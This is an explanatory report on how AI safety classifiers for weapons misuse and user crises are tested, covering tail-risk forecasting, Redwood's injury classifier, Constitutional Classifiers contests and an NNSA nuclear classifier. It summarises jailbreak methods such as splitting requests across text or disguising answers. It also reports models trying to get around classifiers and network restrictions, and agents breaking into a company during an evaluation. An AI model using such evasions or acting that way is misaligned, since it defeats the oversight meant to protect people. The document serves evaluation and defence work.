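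The forecast concerns Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. This is roughly the highest value to expect among *n* queries. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope *a* is negative.
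4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a. (The published formula has the wrong sign for *b*.) Converting back gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of S falls in a nearly straight line at high values.

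In practice, each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> and the worst in 1,000 has 10<sup>−6</sup>. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is 10<sup>−4.5</sup>, or about 1 in 32,000, and for 100,000 queries it is about 1 in 2,400.

Most of the tests concerned requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to fit the line, then forecast the worst query among up to 90,000. They compared the method with one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too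 high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which 100,000 system prompts gave a model different jobs and personalities and the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

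For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Larger test sets improved accuracy, and with 900 queries and a target of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution, so its errors were more often on the cautious side.

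Measuring the elicitation probabilities takes a lot of compute, so in most of these tests Jones and colleagues chose one harmful sentence for each substance and calculated the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. This takes a single run, but it misses cases where the model gives the same information in other words. They also ran a smaller test with repeated sampling, in which any answer containing a key term counted as harmful. The average forecast error in that test was 0.17 powers of ten, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

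The method's main assumption is that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test any shift between them. The method also assumes that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve, and its forecasts vary with which queries are in the test set. The team could generate and check all of the "later" queries, so nobody has verified a forecast for billions of real messages.

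### Better estimates for a single query

Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to measure elicitation probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling over a model's answers. They made the model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its activations, sampled answers from this altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by how probable it was under the original. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method generally matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

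Their results show that testing one answer per query can miss most of the queries a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful queries harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per query, it answered 74% of the queries harmfully at least once. The estimated probability of a harmful answer also depended on wording. It was about one in 8 million for one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 28% for a plain paraphrase of that question.

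The very small estimates are unverified. Angell and colleagues compared them with 10,000 brute-force samples and left out queries for which none of those samples was harmful, so the comparison can't confirm a figure such as one in 8 million. Another language model judged which answers were harmful. If it wrongly labels one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, its false positives could outnumber the truly harmful answers when the real probability is lower than that. Importance sampling has the same weakness here as in an audit. If the original model's rare harmful answers are of a kind the altered model seldom writes, a modest sample will probably miss them all.

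*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the altered model. The method writes many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals. At each pause, it copies the unfinished answers that seem, from the model's activations, to be heading towards the rare outcome, and drops some of the others. Each answer has a weight, and copies share the weight of their group, so the weights always add up to 1. The estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, but a poor grouping makes it noisier. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) offers more general tools for finding and studying rare outputs, and describes the field as still at an early stage.

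### Forecasting a classifier's misses

All of these forecasts and estimates concern what a language model writes. To apply the forecasting method to a safety classifier's misses instead, a developer would need three things it may not have.

A classifier usually gives the same message the same verdict every time, so the message's "elicitation probability" would be either 0 or 1. The developer needs a continuous measure of how close each dangerous message came to being missed, and could use the classifier's score. Suppose 1% of dangerous messages score below 0.6 and 0.1% score below 0.5. If the share keeps falling tenfold for every 0.1, a classifier with a threshold of 0.3 would miss one dangerous message in 100,000.

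Next, the developer needs several hundred dangerous messages that represent those in real traffic, but such messages are scarce. Messages that the classifier found are unsuitable because they exclude the misses the developer is trying to forecast.

Finally, the lowest scores have to follow a smooth curve. Jones and colleagues found such curves for queries that one language model had written from one set of instructions. Real dangerous messages come from many sources, and the classifier may give low scores to a whole kind of dangerous message. If one dangerous message in 10,000 uses a code that the classifier scores at 0.05, the true miss rate in the example is at least ten times the forecast. A sample of 1,000 dangerous messages has a 90% chance of containing none in that code, so the fitted line would probably not show the problem.

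The forecast could still be useful for gradual failures, such as requests that become steadily vaguer. Nobody seems to have published a test of it on a classifier's misses. A developer could first try it on a kind of harm that is common enough to check the forecast.

### Tests built from imagined cases

When real examples are scarce, developers can ask experts or a language model to write dangerous messages. A test built from these messages measures recall on the cases their writers imagined, but it doesn't measure how often those cases occur in use, which can greatly change the overall result. In this invented example, a test has equal numbers of three kinds of request, and two services receive them in different proportions.

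| Kind of request | Recall in the test | Share at service A | Share at service B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| Disguised as research | 90% | 9% | 20% |
| Told as a story | 30% | 1% | 70% |
| **Overall recall** | **73%** | **97.5%** | **49%** |

The test result of 73% is wrong for both services. The separate figures for each kind of request are more useful, because they apply to both services if the test requests resemble the real ones. None of the figures covers kinds of request that the test writers didn't think of. If such requests made up 5% of the dangerous messages at service A and the classifier missed them all, overall recall would be about 93%.

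Test sets written by experts and by language models have different gaps. A weapons specialist knows which questions a capable attacker would need to ask, but can write perhaps a few hundred. If the classifier misses none of 300 requests, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1% for requests like the ones this specialist writes. A language model can write 30,000 requests, which lowers the bound to 0.01% if the classifier again misses none, but those requests may share a style, and the bound then applies only to that style. The bound is more misleading if the same model also wrote the classifier's training data. Checkervarty's probes, for example, did much better on generated conversations than on outside ones.

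Searching for failures has a similar limit. Jones and colleagues note that optimisation can find behaviours too rare to occur in practice and miss others because it searches in the wrong place. A successful search proves that a failure exists and gives the developer something to fix, whereas random sampling may never find a rare danger. But the number of failures found depends mostly on how hard the team looked.

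Evaluators can also combine a constructed test with counts from real traffic. Suppose a classifier catches 30% of expert-written attacks framed as stories, and flags three real ones in a million messages. If the real ones are about as hard to catch, there were probably about ten, of which seven got through. An audit of 10,000 unflagged messages would almost certainly have found none of those seven. The estimate is rough. Even if the 30% is exact, a count of three is compatible with anything from 3 to about 26 attacks. The method gives no estimate for a kind of attack that the classifier never catches, because zero flags are compatible with any number of attacks.

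## How are classifiers for catastrophic misuse and user crises tested in practice?

Real weapons requests are too rare for developers to estimate a classifier's miss rate from them, so companies pay people to attack the classifier and record how often or how quickly it fails. They measure false alarms separately, usually on ordinary traffic. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this approach in 2022 on a substitute harm that was common enough to check against random samples.

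### Redwood's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a classifier to filter the output of a language model that continued fan fiction. The model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The team chose injuries because people can recognise them without special training and a small model can learn the task.

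The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, about 10% of which contained an injury. The team then collected its failures in three rounds and retrained it after each:

1. Contractors wrote snippets that they considered injurious but that the classifier gave less than a 5% chance of being so. This produced 1,492 snippets, though the labellers found an injury in only 46% of them.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets, and the team kept the 12,514 paraphrases that still got past the classifier.
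3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This added 4,904 more.

In the final tests, the classifier rejected any continuation with a score above roughly 0.2%, which meant rejecting about a quarter of harmless snippets. That rate would be unacceptable in a chat service, but false alarms did little harm here because the story model just wrote another continuation. Human raters found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones.

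Retraining doubled the time that contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary text. In a random sample of 100,033 snippets, including 2,447 with injuries, the original classifier missed two and the retrained ones each missed two or three. The low miss rate of about 0.1% therefore came from the strict threshold. With so few misses, the test also can't show whether any of the classifiers is better than another.

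A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* described the first announcement as too positive. The project had aimed for a system with no detectable failures, but the classifier still failed on random samples. Using the tool, a researcher took about 40 minutes to write a blunt description of a violent death that the classifier scored at 0.10%. The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as an injury a character only hints at, because their instructions rewarded the lowest possible score.

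Redwood suspects that much of the increase in attack time came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. If so, the increase shows resistance to only one style of attack. Even against that style, the classifier did poorly at an ordinary threshold of 50%, marking more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites as safe, although labellers had found injuries in most of them. Redwood blames the small size of its models for this and does not think the project proves that the method can't work.

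### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied a similar approach to real dangers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They reasoned that a non-expert needs reliable help with many steps, so a single leaked answer matters less than a method that keeps working.

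The training data start from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules that describe forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each rule. Other steps translate and paraphrase them and wrap them in known kinds of jailbreak. One classifier checks the user's message, and another rescores the assistant's reply after each token, so that the system can stop the reply partway.

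When the team removed the synthetic examples of harmless content on permitted topics and kept only a general pool of harmless text, the classifiers became much worse at stopping attacks at an acceptable false positive rate. They had fewer examples from which to learn where the forbidden topics end.

For the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody submitted a method that got it to answer all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

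But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's public chat service. Sharma and colleagues later built better classifiers that refused far less, but tested them without holding a new contest.

| Version | Test of its defences | Effect on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 active attackers, none with a universal jailbreak | About 44% refused |
| Improved, same subject | Prompts from the contest, replayed; fewer succeeded than against the prototype | False positive rate of about 1.74% |
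| Chemical weapons only | 5,681 constructed attacks of unfamiliar kinds, 95% blocked | 0.38 points more refusals |

The headline results therefore come from different systems. The classifier that withstood thousands of hours of attack was unusable, and tests of the usable ones did not include people trying to break those classifiers specifically. All 5,681 constructed attacks ask one of ten questions about chemical weapons, so they are less varied than a reader might expect from the count. The 0.38-point increase is about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

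Grading was another weak point. The most successful attackers often reworded a question until it was nearly innocent, or got very long answers that happened to contain many of the phrases on the grading list. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been of little use. This suggests the classifier did better than the scores indicate, but it also means the scores don't directly measure how much an answer would help someone cause harm.

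To connect the results to real harm, Sharma and colleagues modelled building a weapon as a process of many steps. Without the classifier, each step has a 95% chance of success. With it, an attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and a partial answer 40% of the time. Partial answers work half the time, so the chance of success per step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% to about two in a million. The drop is so large because the model assumes that one failed step ends the whole attempt. Real attackers could notice some failures and ask again, as the researchers acknowledge, so the benefit would be smaller.

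### Harmless questions in the tail

A low average refusal rate can hide a classifier's errors on rare but harmless inputs. The chemical weapons classifier flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It would therefore interrupt a research chemist much more often than a school pupil. Among 1,000 real chat conversations that a language model had labeled as chemistry, the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4%, nine times the figure for general traffic.

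Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry. Larger classifiers flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness, which supports that explanation. The training data may also have contributed, since a model asked to write harmless chemistry questions may produce mostly easy ones. Generating more graduate-level examples would test this, and the team found in early experiments that adding permitted topics reduced false alarms on those topics.

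### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how further testing broke the earlier design. Some attackers scattered a request through a longer text, and others had the assistant disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. The team responded with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

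To reduce running costs, the final version works as a cascade, like Google DeepMind's system for Gemini. An activation probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the language model at 0.45. The combination stopped more attacks than either classifier alone, and their errors were less similar than those of two language-model classifiers. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests, so unusual but legitimate science remains a problem for the first stage.

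Attackers in the new contests had eight questions to get answered. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk weakness if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They compared four systems:

| System | High-risk weaknesses | Attack queries | Weaknesses per million queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
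| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final version has the lowest rate of weaknesses, but testers found only one, in 198,000 queries and an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. If it were as weak as the earlier design, they would find 3.7 on average in that many queries, and would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that judging whole exchanges helps is somewhat stronger. Testers found 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries across the three systems that do this, less than half the earlier design's rate. This comparison is still rough, because one person may send thousands of similar queries and the contests did not all use the same questions and rewards.

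Contestants can also miss a universal jailbreak that exists. No contestant found a method that made the two-model cascade answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model, but expert testers outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the final version's refusal rate on a month of real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where the classifier scored traffic without blocking it. They contrast the resulting 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but that earlier figure comes from a classifier with different rules and a much smaller sample. In their own comparison, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. The reduction in compute is larger, since the final version needs about 3.5% of the extra compute that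 the earlier design needed.

A refusal rate is easy to measure because it requires no labels, and it approximates the false positive rate when nearly all traffic is harmless. But it doesn't measure how many dangerous exchanges the classifier misses. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the classifier flags 500 exchanges in a million. If ten of the million were dangerous, it might have caught all ten or none, and the refusal rate would be the same.

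### A nuclear classifier built with the US government

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, was best placed to recognise dangerous questions about them. But it couldn't tell Anthropic everything it knew about what a weapons programme needs, because some of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic, in turn, couldn't share users' conversations with the NNSA without breaching their privacy.

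NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a level of secrecy low enough to share with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier. To test the classifier, Anthropic generated several hundred prompts based on examples from the NNSA, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA for checking. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

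The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right on 96.2% overall. Its only errors were missed concerning prompts, which made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones. About 73% of the prompts must therefore have been concerning, which leaves roughly 80 harmless prompts in a test of 300.

The classifier raised no false alarms in 80 tests, so its actual false positive rate could be as high as 3.7%, by the calculation for tests without failures. If the harmless prompts were all about nuclear subjects, this bound applies to nuclear conversations, and the rate on ordinary traffic is probably far lower. Still, the result only weakly supports Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier would not flag legitimate teaching or research. The developers also refined the classifier after each round of feedback, so the results may overstate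 its accuracy unless the final round used new prompts.

The classifier raised false alarms in live use, though it had raised none in the test. While Anthropic was running it on a share of Claude's traffic, news from the Middle East prompted many people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which summarises and reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussion of current events. A test set written before the news broke could easily contain no such conversations. Some cases may stay ambiguous even with better data, because a researcher and a would-be bomb maker can ask similar questions, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out.

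Anthropic also reports that the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts sent by some of its own testers, who didn't know it was running. This blind test confirms that the live system works from end to end, but it doesn't measure live recall, because staff who write concerning prompts on purpose may make them more obvious than a real user would. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on live traffic but gives no detection or false positive rate for that traffic.

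### What developers disclosed about newer models

In 2026, developers made several kinds of claims about the safeguards on their newest models, often in system cards, the testing reports published with a release. These claims are hard to compare because developers measured different things.

Anthropic describes the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 as effective at detecting cyber use. Recognizing that a request is about cybersecurity is easier than detecting an attack, since a defender and an attacker may both ask about the same vulnerability. OpenAI tested its production safeguards against the July 2026 incident in which its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and it believes the safeguards would have prevented the break-in. Replaying a real case avoids the artificial style of synthetic prompts, but one case can't show how often the safeguards work,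 and developers can only replay incidents that somebody noticed.

The origin of test prompts matters for the same reason. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model on difficult requests from real traffic and from human attackers, including severe cases where the danger comes from context rather than an explicit request. These requests should resemble real dangers more closely than prompts written from a list of rules. But the tests scored the model's replies, and a model can refuse a request that its classifier would have missed, so good replies are not evidence that the classifier has good recall.

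False positives are the easiest figure to improve, because a developer can lower them by forbidding less as well as by building a better classifier. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports Anthropic's claim that the new model's classifiers would trigger 85% less often, and adds that triggers on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic changed its policy at the same time and now lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, while still blocking such searches in compiled programs. Some of the drop may therefore come from the looser policy. Rescoring the old classifier's flags under the new policy would separate the effect of that change from any improvement in the classifier.

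Outsiders can check for false alarms without dangerous material. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, seconds0 put harmless MMLU questions to Fable 5 and used Claude Opus 4.8 as a control. This test is cheap and anyone can repeat it. But the company can retune the classifier without changing the model, so the result can go out of date without notice.

Finding harmful inputs that a classifier misses requires more access. Anthropic worked with testers from the US and UK governments, who found weaknesses in its classifiers before and after release. Some weaknesses let hidden instructions mislead the classifier, and Anthropic says it has since fixed these. Discoveries after release show that the developer's own testing was incomplete.

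It is also unclear how far results carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. If those protections include an activation probe, Anthropic has to fit the probe to the new model's activations and measure its recall again.

Monitoring figures have a different limitation, since they count only what the monitoring catches. Anthropic reports that during internal use, Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and that these and a few related attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the monitoring catches only half of such attempts, the true rate is twice as high. In a September 2026 note on alignment testing, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and the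 same is true of tests on classifiers.

### Detecting a user in crisis

Thousands of hours of paid attacks on a classifier are poor evidence of how well it would recognise someone in a suicidal crisis, because that person usually isn't trying to get past it. The harder problem is indirect language, such as "I've found a home for the cat, so that's everything sorted", which could be a farewell or a remark about moving house. It may be impossible to tell which without the rest of the conversation.

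Tests easily leave such messages out. McKenzie and colleagues removed the ambiguous cases from their test, and the probes for high-stakes situations still did relatively badly on texts about mental health. Results on an assistant's replies do not fill this gap, because they don't measure the share of crises that a classifier would catch. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 responds about as well as earlier models to prompts about user wellbeing.

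A developer also has to decide whether the classifier should detect messages that express suicidal thoughts or predict who will attempt suicide. A trained reader can label messages for the first task, but labels for the second require knowing what happened later. Precision differs greatly between the two tasks.

In a hypothetical example, a million people each have one conversation, and 1,000 of them express suicidal thoughts. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 900 of those conversations and 9,990 others, for a precision of 8.3%. Suppose ten of the 1,000 attempt suicide within a month, and the classifier flagged nine of them. If its flags are treated as predictions of an attempt, their precision is 0.08%. Even a perfect detector of suicidal thoughts would reach only 1%, because most people who express them do not make an attempt in that period. Reading the text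 more accurately can't remove this limit, although information from outside the conversation might.

False positives also add up for each user. If a classifier has a false positive rate of 0.05% per message and its errors are independent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages a year has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, the errors would probably cluster, so that some people, such as nurses or crime writers, get many flags and most get none.

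The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. Showing a helpline number briefly irritates the user. Having an employee read the conversation intrudes on the user's privacy, and sending the police to someone's home can do serious harm. The table applies the rule for weighing misses against false alarms, with the harm of a miss set at an invented value of 10,000.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Act when the chance of a crisis is at least |
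|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | 1 | 0.01% |
| Ask a trained person to read the conversation | 100 | 1% |
| Contact the emergency services | 2,000 | 17% |

A service with all three responses needs three thresholds, so one recall figure isn't enough to describe it. The table also assumes that each response prevents the same amount of harm. A helpline number probably prevents less harm than a visit, so failing to show it matters less, which raises the first threshold. Each miss should be weighted by the harm that the response would have prevented, and estimating that requires evidence about what helps people in crisis.

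Auditing real conversations is more practical for user crises than for weapons requests if crises are more common. In the invented example, the classifier misses 100 crises among about 989,000 unflagged conversations. To find around 30 of them, enough for a rough estimate of recall, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations, or perhaps fewer with a stratified sample. Reviewers should see the whole conversation, because a single message may be ambiguous, but not the classifier's score, which could influence their judgement.

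Privacy is the main obstacle to testing these classifiers on real users' messages. Anthropic and the NNSA avoided it by testing their nuclear classifier on synthetic prompts, but synthetic crisis messages may be more explicit than real ones. A classifier could do well on them and still miss people who only hint that they are in crisis.

### What each programme measured

| Programme | Measured | Left open |
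|---|---|---|
| Redwood, 2022 | Misses among 2,447 injuries in random text; minutes needed to find a failure | How often it misses blunt injuries written by skilled attackers |
| Constitutional Classifiers, prototype, 2025 | How many of ten weapons questions paid attackers could get answered | Whether it would hold up at a tolerable refusal rate |
| Constitutional Classifiers, chemical weapons, 2025 | Share of constructed attacks blocked; refusals in live traffic and on chemistry questions | Resistance to people attacking this version; misses in live traffic |
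| Constitutional Classifiers++, final version, 2026 | Weaknesses found per attack query; refusals over a month of live traffic | How many refusals were right; misses in live traffic |
| Nuclear classifier, 2025 | Detection and false alarms on several hundred synthetic prompts | Both rates in live traffic |

Of these programmes, only Redwood's measured the miss rate on a random sample of the text its classifier was meant to filter. This was possible because injuries appeared in 2.4% of the snippets and ordinary readers could label them. Developers could probably come closer to this kind of measurement with a crisis classifier than with a weapons classifier, because people in distress should appear more often in a random sample and have less reason to hide.
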